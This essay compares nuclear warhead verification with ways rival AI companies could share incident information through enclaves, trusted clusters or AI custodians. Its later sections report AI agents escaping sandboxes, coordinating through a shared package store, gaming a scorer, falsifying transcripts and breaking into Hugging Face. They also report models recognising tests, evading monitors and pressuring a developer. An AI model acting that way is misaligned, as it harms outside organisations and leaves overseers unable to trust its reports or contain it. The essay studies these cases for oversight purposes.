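For a single object, only the inspector's belief in the true value counts, because every other value has a true probability of zero. Suppose a property has four possible values and the inspector starts by giving each a 25% chance. If the measurement raises the inspector's belief in the true value to 50%, the inspector learns log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.25), or 1 bit. If it raises that belief to 100%, the inspector learns 2 bits. If a misleading measurement lowers it to 5%, the inspector learns −2.3 bits.

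Shannon entropy, the usual measure, tracks how sure the inspector is, not whether the inspector is right. In the last case, if the inspector now gives one wrong value an 85% chance and the other three 5% each, entropy counts this as a gain of about 1.2 bits, even though a host has little reason to mind an inspector who is confidently wrong. Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads with a single invented property and up to 100 measurements of each. Their measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's best guess, compared with 0.45 for entropy.

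What the inspector learns, averaged over many warheads and measurements, has two parts. *Natural learning* depends on how closely the data reflect real differences between warheads, and the host can calculate it without knowing the inspector's beliefs. *Corrective learning* depends on how wrong the inspector was to begin with, which the host can only guess. Corrective learning is never negative on average, so the total is at least as large as natural learning, but it has no general maximum.

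The minimum can be far below what an inspector learns. If all warheads of a type are identical, the data have no differences to follow and natural learning is zero, but a measurement could reveal the whole design to an inspector who did not know it. In the four-value example, all 2 bits would be corrective learning. Macdonald and Kemp's equations give zero natural learning for the fixed features of a warhead type, which are what a host most wants to protect. The host therefore still has to guess what the inspector already knows, and a pessimistic guess is preferable.

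They also simulated a secret key, a hidden number added to the true value before each measurement, which works roughly like a foil. The inspector's estimates then settled on average 9.5 units from the true mean of 40, and the learning was negative in almost every case. But the simulated inspector used a faulty model of the measurement. A better statistician might stay uncertain instead of reaching a wrong answer, or might work out the key.

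### A thousand single numbers

The measure also covers repeated readings. The inspector usually learns less from each reading than from the one before, but the total amount learned keeps growing on average. Its limit depends on what a single reading contains.

The MIT designs send a cone of radiation through the object and collect whatever gets through in one detector, with no image. Leaving out the foil and the resonances, each reading is a single number:

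reading = average over all rays of e^(−material along the ray)

The inspector can't calculate even the total mass from one such number, because different objects can produce the same one. For example, if a beam has only two rays and each loses half its strength, the average loss is 50%. The average is also 50% if one ray loses 10% and the other 90%, but in that case the object has 74% more material in the way.

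Readings from every possible position, however, determine the object uniquely, according to an earlier proof by Uhlmann cited in Lai, Uhlmann and colleagues (2021), *Single pixel X-ray Transform and Related Inverse Problems*. The inspector needs this property because it means no hoax can match a genuine warhead from every position, but the host has reason to dislike it because the full set of readings also describes the warhead. Lai and colleagues reconstructed simulated objects from such readings. Their method worked well for low-density objects, even with mild noise, but could fail for dense ones.

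In 2026, Fichtlscherer and colleagues, including Kemp, simulated a solid ball and two layered spheres, calculated 1,030 single-number readings of each from different positions, and added 1% noise. A program then searched for the object that best fitted the readings, favoring a few sharp boundaries over many gradual changes. It recovered the layers of all three objects, but only on a coarse grid of 20 cells in each direction.

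The simulation was easier for the inspector than a real inspection would be:

| | Simulation | Full MIT protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Round, so only the distance from the centre matters | Whatever the item's real shape is |
| Position | Centre known | The item may sit off-centre in its box |
| Radiation | One energy | Many energies, with resonances |
| Foil | None | Secret, and ideally new for each angle |
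| Readings | 1,030 of one object | Perhaps two or three angles per object |

The densities were also arbitrary, not those of real weapon materials, so the result does not mean that an inspector could reconstruct a warhead from a normal MIT inspection. But it does rule out the argument that the protocol is safe because a detector that records no image can't reveal a shape. Any protection against an inspector who takes many readings has to come from the foil and a limit on the number of readings.

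A treaty covering 350 identical warheads, each measured from three angles, would produce 1,050 readings of the same design. If the host used one foil for all of them, the foil would add only one unknown factor, and an inspector with a thousand readings could probably solve for that too. Using a new foil for each angle adds an unknown for every reading, which is far better for the host.

Even new foils can leak information if the host chooses them carelessly. Engel and Danagoulian suggest building filters from a set of thin discs that can be combined to any thickness from zero to 6 centimetres. Suppose a host picks thicknesses from that range at random, with every thickness equally likely, and measures 100 identical round components through the same spot. Each reading gives the combined thickness of component and filter, which on its own is a harmless upper limit on the component's thickness.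 But the thinnest of the 100 filters will typically be about 0.6 millimetres, so the lowest reading will usually give the component's thickness to within a millimetre. Leaving out the thin filters helps only if the inspector does not know the minimum filter thickness.

The same thing happens with thresholds, where ten yes-or-no answers can narrow a secret mass to a thousandth of its original range. In both cases, each answer taken alone passes the host's check for secrets. The two sides therefore have to agree, before the first reading, on the number of readings for the whole treaty as well as for each warhead, and count every retest. They also have to agree on how the inspector will choose the angles, but not on the angles themselves, because a host that knew them in advance could build a hoax that passes at those angles, like the box that passed head-on.

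### A neural network in place of the reference item

All the MIT schemes still need a genuine warhead for comparison. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes a scheme that does not. A neutron source makes the uranium-235 in a warhead component fission, and the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The host has plugged 60% of the holes in a random pattern that it keeps secret. An array of bubble detectors behind the wall counts the neutrons. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then determines whether the component contains enough uranium of sufficient enrichment.

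The host and inspector would train the network together on simulations of genuine and fake components, then seal the program. During the inspection, the host would build the wall, the inspector would start the source, and the network would classify the counts. Lyu and colleagues argue that the wall hides the component's shape, and that doing without a reference item eliminates both a source of leaks and the doubt about whether that item is genuine.

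They support this with computer simulations, but their paper gives no figure for the network's accuracy. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project had completed only its first step. In the simulations, fakes with too little uranium-235 produced visibly fewer neutrons, but the network accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a genuine component. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a success, since a network that accepts loose pieces can't be relying on the design. For an inspector, this makes the scheme an attribute test. It would detect missing uranium, but a host could hand over uranium in any form and keep the warhead.

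Dropping the reference item also moves the initialization problem to the training data, which comes from the host's declaration. The network may learn to recognise the wrong thing if the declaration is vague, but a detailed declaration gives away secrets before the first measurement.

The random wall has the same weakness as randomly chosen filters. Over many inspections with different patterns, each hole is open about 40% of the time. If an inspector keeps the raw counts and averages them, the patterns cancel out, leaving a blurred image of the component. Lyu and colleagues show that a single wall hides the shape, but they do not examine what an inspector could learn by combining measurements from many walls.

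## Does the host–inspector dispute return when the machine is a modern computer?

The neural network that Lyu and colleagues propose would have to run on a modern processor, as would almost any machine custodian for written secrets, such as reports of AI incidents. Neither the host nor the inspector will have made that processor, and neither can read its circuits the way an enthusiast can read those of a 6502. Chip makers partly address this problem with processors that isolate one computation from everything else on the computer and sign a statement identifying the software being run.

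### How a processor vouches for its software

Engineers call the isolated computation an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
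3. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, the same kind of short number that Sandia's TRIS uses to check its programs.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with a fresh random number from the user, so nobody can replay an old statement.
5. The user compares the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes with those of the agreed software, and only then sends any data.

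A hash on its own shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from its published source and get a bit-for-bit identical file. One honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

Two rivals can use an enclave as a custodian. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree to run a short program in the enclave that compares the two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the signed statement before sending in a balance. Each is therefore the host of one secret and the inspector of the other, as companies exchanging incident reports would be.

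### A trial with a secret on each side

Trask and colleagues tried this with a commercial AI model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, tested the model with unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google would not share the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The evaluators did not want Google to see the prompts, because prompts that end up in training data inflate later scores. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data, so the new trial was the first in which both sides had something valuable to protect.

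The inspector still had to take a good deal on trust, because Google filled several roles at once:

| Role | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Owner of the secret model | Google DeepMind |
| Owner of the secret prompts | MLCommons, with AVERI handling them |
| Operator of the computer | Google Cloud |
| Makers of the chips | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Signing and checking the enclave's statement | Google's services |

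The software was another difficulty. The millionaires can both read their short program, but a company's code for running a model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google would have had to rewrite too much of its software to do this, so nobody outside the company could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement, although the Los Alamos design principles would have ruled out such a "black box".

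The trial is good evidence that an enclave can run a real evaluation while two cooperative organisations keep their secrets. It resembles the warhead programmes' host-driven demonstrations, in which the party with the most to hide also supplied most of the equipment. A rival would probably want somebody else to run the computer and check the statement.

### Why the chip maker matters

Even with an enclave, somebody has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's protection holds as long as the computer's operator and the manufacturer do not work together against the user. A company renting a server can reasonably assume they won't, but a state is less likely to if the manufacturer is in a rival's territory and the rival's government can put pressure on it.

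The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer about what they do. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator cannot single out a victim. This is a sound response to the risk of a dishonest operator, but a dishonest manufacturer could misuse its certificates to vouch for a computer that was not running an enclave at all.

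Random selection does not help much here, because it depends on identical copies. Enclave chips differ on purpose, since each contains its own secret numbers. A laboratory that dissects one chip cannot find out whether the manufacturer kept a record of the numbers in another.

Designers who built warhead detectors from ordinary commercial parts could at least choose suppliers that had no role in the inspection. An enclave's manufacturer has a continuing role, because every statement the enclave signs depends on the manufacturer's certificates and discretion.

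### What Baker took from nuclear inspections

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks whether inspectors of AI development would face any problem that nuclear inspectors had not already overcome. He considers rules on training large models, with checks that rely on mechanisms built into the chips. He is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that states have managed before.

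Secrecy is his main example. Nearly all states declared the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States have accepted cameras and inspectors close to secret centrifuge designs. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put soft covers over the objects inside, so inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

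Baker also found that the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors and by the early 1970s covered all the nuclear sites a state declared. It began searching for undeclared sites only after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones the agency was inspecting. Baker concludes that governments should set up a limited system for AI early and give it powers that are easy to extend. Iraq's case also shows the risk in this advice, because the gap in the IAEA's system lasted about twenty years and closed only after a near disaster.

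Baker's precedents are less encouraging for a machine custodian than for inspections in general. A soft cover hides a warhead's shape, and both sides can see that it is only a cover. None of his examples required an inspector to trust a machine that had received the secret and reported only a verdict. His optimism also depends on someone developing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and whether that can be done for warheads is still unsettled.

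### Vetted devices and a jointly guarded cluster

Two years later, Baker and several co-authors, most of them at the research organisation RAND, proposed six largely separate ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as electric power.

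Security features inside the chips, including enclaves, would give the clearest view, but people with physical access to such chips have defeated these protections before. Baker and colleagues therefore also look to separate devices, which can be simpler and can come from a supplier the inspector trusts.

Their rules for making these devices acceptable to both sides closely resemble the Los Alamos procedure of 2012. All parties would use the same design, as simple as possible, with published plans that both sides had examined and perhaps drawn up together. The host would scan the devices, take apart a random sample, watch their manufacture and limit how much data the devices could send out. The inspector would rely on its own suppliers, on enclosures that show tampering, and on inspections of a random sample.

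The proposal closest to a machine custodian is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the two sides guard together. The inspector supplies, secures and operates the chips. The host controls the space around them. It blocks radio signals and unauthorised cables, supervises the operators, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and measures how much data comes out.

This arrangement eases the dispute over who has the last private look at the machine. The host doesn't need to open the computers if it can be sure that nothing leaves the room except the agreed answer. A file can be taken to a building that both sides have chosen. The same arrangement would be hard to make for warheads, because the detector has to go to the weapon, which is usually in a plant full of the host's other secrets.

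However, counting the output protects some secrets better than others. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of billions of bytes, so nobody could leak a useful part of them in a few yes-or-no answers. But the crucial sentence of an incident report might have only 100 characters, or 800 bits, and a rigged program could spell it out in 800 yes-or-no answers that each looked harmless. The host would therefore still want to know what the inspector's computers were running.

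Baker and colleagues also mention running a computation on devices from different suppliers. This helps the inspector, because a fault planted by only one supplier would show up as a mismatch between the devices' answers. But if both devices receive the secret, the host has to worry about leaks from either.

### Matching a chip to its declared design

If neither side trusts the other's suppliers, the two sides could ask the manufacturer to disclose a chip's design and then check real chips against it. Baker and colleagues divide this into several tasks. A laboratory first photographs a sample chip with an electron microscope, as in the blind trial at Bochum, to see whether the chip matches the declared layout. Engineers then have to show that the layout corresponds to the declared circuit and that the circuit contains no hidden function.

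A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The laboratory could save time by stripping many copies of the chip, each to a different layer, and photographing them all at once, but this destroys more chips and requires more equipment. Deriving the layout again from the design files would avoid some of the work, but chip companies use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on a single design, and their software may produce a slightly different layout each time. Searching for a hidden function is harder still, because comparing a chip with its design files can't reveal a function that the designer hid in those files. Proving mathematically that a circuit does only what it should is laborious, and Baker and colleagues consider it difficult for complicated hardware.

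Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies in their report have not been built or have not faced serious attempts to break them. They list trusted clusters, devices to tap the data between chips, tamper-proof enclosures and ways to match a scanned chip to its design as work still to be done. Until there is substantial progress, they expect that a state could get around the technical checks. In early 2025, there was little or no research on most of these problems.

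The 2026 trial with Gemini has since tested enclaves. It ran on Google's computers and relied on Google's services, so it did not test the jointly guarded room or ways to check chips from an untrusted supplier.

A custodian of incident reports would be an easier place to start than oversight of a whole industry. Baker and colleagues worry that millions of insecure AI chips could need replacing, at a cost of around $120 billion for 4 million chips at $30,000 each. A custodian might need only a few computers, and could use old or slow ones if these were easier to check.

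### An AI model as the trusted third party

An ordinary program can compare two numbers, but it may not recognize the same failure when two companies describe it in different words. A person could read both reports and say whether they match. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers a neutral intermediary of this kind for tests of AI models, but expects political difficulty because model owners would have to give up some control.

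In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose giving the job to an AI model. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs it may receive and the answers it may give. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "YES" or "NO". In another, research groups submit descriptions of unfinished projects and learn only whether they are competing, which is close to what companies with matching incidents would want to know.

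Shumailov and colleagues imagine hardware similar to the AVNG's. The model runs on a chip that the parties have X-rayed and compared with its blueprints. A metal enclosure blocks stray signals, the memory loses its contents without power, and the parties switch the machine off and on to erase what it has read. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest AI auditors, because they can follow up on what they find, as human inspectors can, but their memory can then be wiped.

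These precautions deal with leaks but do much less to show the inspector that the answer is right. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme offers weaker, more heuristic guarantees than cryptography, and that it is still hard to ensure that a model works as intended. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether colourings of a thousand random graphs obeyed a simple rule, it was right only 35% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so competence is now the smaller worry.

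The larger worry is that nobody can check a large model part by part, as a specialist can check each line of Kütt and Glaser's short detector program. The model consists of billions of numbers, and an engineer can't tell what any one of them is for by looking at it. A hash proves that the numbers in the machine are the agreed ones. It detects altered copies better than random selection of hardware could, because changing even one number changes the hash. But like random selection, it can't reveal a flaw in the agreed version itself.

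Publishing the model would let both sides study it, but it would also help a cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to hide an incident and that the model misses it in one in every thousand wordings of the company's report. With its own copy of the model, the company could privately test 5,000 wordings and have a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Shumailov and colleagues warn of this danger in general terms. Keeping the model secret would prevent such private testing, but the parties would then have to trust whoever held it.

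The rivals would in any case have to trust whoever trained the model. The developer is a supplier, like the chip maker, and if the rivals are AI companies, the developer of a capable model may well be one of the companies whose incidents the model is supposed to judge.

### Testing a custodian that may recognise the test

Warhead inspectors worry about a hidden program that gives correct answers only during tests. An AI model could develop this behaviour without anyone having planted it.

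The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of the runs of one test whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

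AISI studied models that carry out long tasks as agents. A custodian with the narrow task of reading documents and answering a question might behave differently, so applying AISI's results to it is an inference. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem only if it changes the model's answers. A model that suspected a test every time, including in real use, would still give the inspector a fair sample of its behaviour.

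It is unclear how often that happens. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested seemed to influence a concrete choice. But the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models had recognised the test. A rival that saw only a custodian's "YES" or "NO" would have much less evidence than either of them to settle such a question.

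An AI custodian is in one way easier to test than a warhead detector, because a realistic test of the detector requires the host's plutonium. An inspector can invent incident reports with almost no effort and could mix them with real ones, which is very hard to do with warheads. The inspector can also restart a model without memory from the same state thousands of times.

Making the invented reports convincing is more difficult. A radiation detector responds to a few properties of an object, whereas a model processes every detail of a document, and any detail might look made up. Genuine reports would be the best test material, but the other side's reports are the secrets the machine is there to protect. The inspector could test the machine with its own reports, but would learn from them only to the extent that its rival has similar incidents and writes about them in a similar way.

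The inspector could not read the model's reasoning either, since it would be full of the host's secrets. An AISI experiment gives an idea of how much an inspector might miss without it. Models were told to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards got out unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

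A second AI model could sit inside the barrier, read the first one's reasoning and raise an alarm. The two sides would then have to authenticate the second model too, and the first model's written reasoning might reveal less than they hoped. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

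Shumailov and colleagues noticed that their model was bad at checking the coloured graphs itself but more often wrote a correct program for checking them. This suggests a way round part of the problem. Host and inspector could ask an AI model to write the custodian's program before any secrets were involved, examine it line by line, and run only that program in the enclave. This would work for questions that people can state exactly, such as whether two companies ran the same version of a software library. It is much harder to write a program that both sides can read for judging whether two written accounts describe the same failure.

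## What could such a machine tell rivals about an AI incident?

Some governments already require AI companies to report serious incidents. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither law requires companies to tell their competitors, but the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share some information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other.

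Companies are more willing to disclose flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows the company to report these flaws to public bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the software maker's consent. The policy sets no strict timetable for publication.

The nearest thing to a custodian between rivals is a group of people at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In early 2026 it ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root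 cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR now wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-documented incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

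OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that the sandboxes all fetched software from a shared store, Artifactory, which did not isolate its users from one another. Agents could leave each other messages by creating directories there, and about 1,200 eventually used this message board.

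Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They hesitated to submit them because the paper on the test had led them to think an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the cheat would have worked. The agents instead spent days trying to fool the scorer, and targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of how the scorer worked.

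On the morning of 10 July an OpenAI agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made the server share unrelated data. By that afternoon another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking anyone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

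OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and its choices show what a company wants to protect. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. It also removed some figures about the extremely long transcripts and half of a name that one agent had chosen for itself. The missing half probably hinted at the size of that agent's unusually large budget. Such details reveal how capable a model is and how much a company spends running it.

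A company also has weaknesses to hide, at least until it has repaired them. On 8 July, any attacker inside OpenAI's network would have benefited from knowing that Artifactory let users see each other's activity. Some details, such as how to build the malicious dataset, would help an imitator anywhere. OpenAI let METR describe much of this in August, when the attack was over. A machine custodian would therefore have been most useful in the six weeks before that, and would be even more useful for an incident that a company never meant to publish.

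### Yes-or-no answers

METR's investigators read the secret material themselves. Suppose that OpenAI had instead given it to a machine that could release only attributes, the yes-or-no properties that many warhead detectors test for. The questions and the last two columns here are illustrations, but the answers follow from METR's findings and, for the last row, from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*:

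| Question | Answer | What a rival learns | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did agents leave the test environment? | Yes | Containment can fail during a test of this kind | Find the same gap in its own environment |
| Did agents in separate sandboxes communicate? | Yes | It should check the isolation between agents too | Tell which shared service carried the messages |
| Did agents break into another organisation? | Yes | The harm reached outsiders | Tell whether it was a victim itself, or which credentials to cancel |
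| Did agents falsify records of their own actions? | Yes | Transcripts alone are weak evidence | Recognise a falsified entry |
| Was the main model intended for release? | No | Prototypes need containment as well | Learn what in the training produced this behaviour |

A rival that received these five answers on 12 July would have had good reason to pause its own hacking tests, but it would not have known what to repair before restarting them. None of the answers contains the most useful fact, that a shared package store let agents exchange messages.

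A correct answer can also mislead. One of the seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on was whether agents took active steps to conceal their actions. They did, but in the cases METR saw where agents reasoned about altering transcripts, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary of the report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A rival that saw only "yes" might conclude that OpenAI's models were hiding their actions from their developers, which is a different and more alarming problem.

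Numerical thresholds are harder to set for an AI incident than they were for plutonium, whose mass may be hard to measure but has a unit both sides understand. A program that METR used to classify transcripts found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, came to about 50%. If the agreed question were whether at least a third of agents showed such interest, the light's result would depend on how the criteria were worded.

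The same trouble arises with the thresholds that companies set for themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A machine with one light for "threshold crossed" would have to turn that doubt into a yes or a no. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Without such claims, an attribute machine has little to test.

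### Matching two incidents

A template comparison, in which the machine reports only whether two things match, would let companies avoid publishing any answer about a single incident. There is something to compare, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also had agents escape sandboxes to cheat on tasks. To keep the example simple, suppose that each company fills in a form with six lines and that a program compares the forms. The second company here is invented:

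| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks were impossible | Yes | Yes |
| Agents tried to cheat the scorer | Yes | Yes |
| Agents misused a shared package store | Yes | Yes |
| Agents worked together | Yes | No |
| Agents falsified records | Yes | No |
| Agents broke into another organisation | Yes | No |

The forms agree on three of six lines. If a match requires four, the machine reports that the incidents differ. But the three matching lines describe causes, and the rest describe what the agents went on to do. If the companies had decided to count each cause twice, the forms would score six out of nine and pass a limit of 60%. The companies would have to decide in advance whether "the same failure" means the same cause or the same harm. An engineer who wants to prevent the next incident cares mostly about causes.

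If the machine reported a match, each company would know that the failure was not unique to its own staff or models. It could look for a tool or training method that both companies use, and its lawyers might let its engineers talk to the other company's. It would not know which lines of the form had matched or how the other company had fixed the fault. A report of no match would be harder to use, because the incidents might differ or somebody might have filled in a form carelessly.

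Forms this short are also easy to guess, because six yes-or-no lines allow only 64 different forms. If a match requires all six lines to agree, it reveals the other company's entire form, and a company with no incident of its own could file invented forms until one matched. Filings, like repeated warhead measurements, would need a limit, perhaps with a penalty for false ones.

### How a report differs from a warhead

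When two sides inspect a warhead in a container, both can see what they are measuring, although the host may have other warheads hidden elsewhere that no information barrier would reveal. An AI incident has no such clear boundary, so somebody has to decide where it begins and ends. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR's agreement covered neither. A machine that received only the agreed records could answer every question correctly and still leave a rival thinking the trouble lasted less than three weeks.

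The owner also chooses which records from those dates to hand over. METR's team first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied fuller sets, and they substantially expanded and revised the report. A machine would have answered from the first set, and its green light would not have shown that the records were incomplete.

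A company can also file nothing, perhaps because it is hiding an incident or because it does not know about it. OpenAI did not know about its incident while its agents were inside Hugging Face, so it could honestly have answered no if asked on 11 July whether it had had one.

In an AI incident, the AI agents themselves may falsify the evidence, a problem that warhead inspection doesn't have. OpenAI's agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false results produced this way. METR found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. An honest company might therefore unknowingly feed false records into a machine that works correctly. Copying the records to a system the agents can't reach would help, but in this case the agents were interfering with the commands themselves,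 before anything was recorded.

AI incidents also lack a reliable reference item. A warhead on a deployed missile can serve as one because a state has good reason to keep real warheads there. Companies have no comparable reason to make an incident report complete, so a match between two reports proves only that the reports are alike. Companies could use a publicly investigated incident as the reference, and the Hugging Face case is the obvious candidate. But METR's data on that case lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity, and it did not ask how the behaviour arose in training, which is probably what another developer would most want to compare.

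Warhead inspectors can wait weeks for an answer, but a warning about rogue agents loses value every hour. Less than three days passed between the first message on the board and the first code that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers. The report appeared on 26 August, four weeks after METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July. A machine could compare two forms in a second, but that would speed up only the last step, after people had noticed the incident and worked out what happened.

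Rivals could make a short answer more useful by agreeing on a list of recommended actions before anything goes wrong. After an incident, the machine would release the number of an action, such as "check whether users of your package store can see each other". A number from a list of a hundred carries less than seven bits, too little to describe a model or copy an attack. But somebody has to think of each action in advance. The list would work well for leaked credentials and other familiar faults, but probably nobody would have included a message board in a software cache before July 2026. If the list didn't cover an incident, rivals would want to ask follow-up questions, and each answer would reveal a little more.

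### Sealed declarations

A company that can't publish its records now could still commit to them. Perry and his co-author Daniil Zhukov have worked out such a scheme for warheads. Whenever a state moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other side a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A simple way to make one is to hash the record together with a long random number, which would expose any later change. Without the random number, a rival could guess a short record, for example by hashing all 64 versions of the six-line form and seeing which one matched.

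The envelopes for each warhead form a chain, which Perry and Zhukov call a "Warhead Passport", so a state can't quietly rewrite an old entry. With each new entry, the state supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty, for example that the warhead has not gone to an undeclared site. From time to time, the state must also open old entries selected in a challenge from the other side. The hashes combine an American standard with a Russian one and remain secure as long as either does. The team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

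AI companies could do something similar with their incident logs. Each company would seal an entry every day, even when nothing had happened, so that the existence of an entry wouldn't reveal whether there had been an incident. After a year, when the company had repaired most of the faults, it would open a random selection of entries. These would show what it had recorded and when, and would prevent it from later changing its account to look better.

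The seal fixes a record's contents but doesn't make them accurate. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases in which the United States and Russia track their own warheads. They argue that both states have strong reasons to keep these databases accurate, because an error could mean a lost weapon and a false second set of books might contradict foreign intelligence. An AI company has less need for a perfect incident log. METR urges companies to keep systematic logs, which suggests that not all of them do.

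Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of a company's 100 entries are false and its rivals open 10 at random. They have a 42% chance of opening at least one false entry, but they will recognise it only if they have other evidence, such as the logs of an organisation that the agents attacked. In the July case, OpenAI's entries for the first days of the attack would have recorded no break-in, because the company had not noticed one. Opening them later would have shown when OpenAI found out, which would interest a regulator or a court, but it would have been far too late to warn another laboratory.

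### Assessors inside the companies

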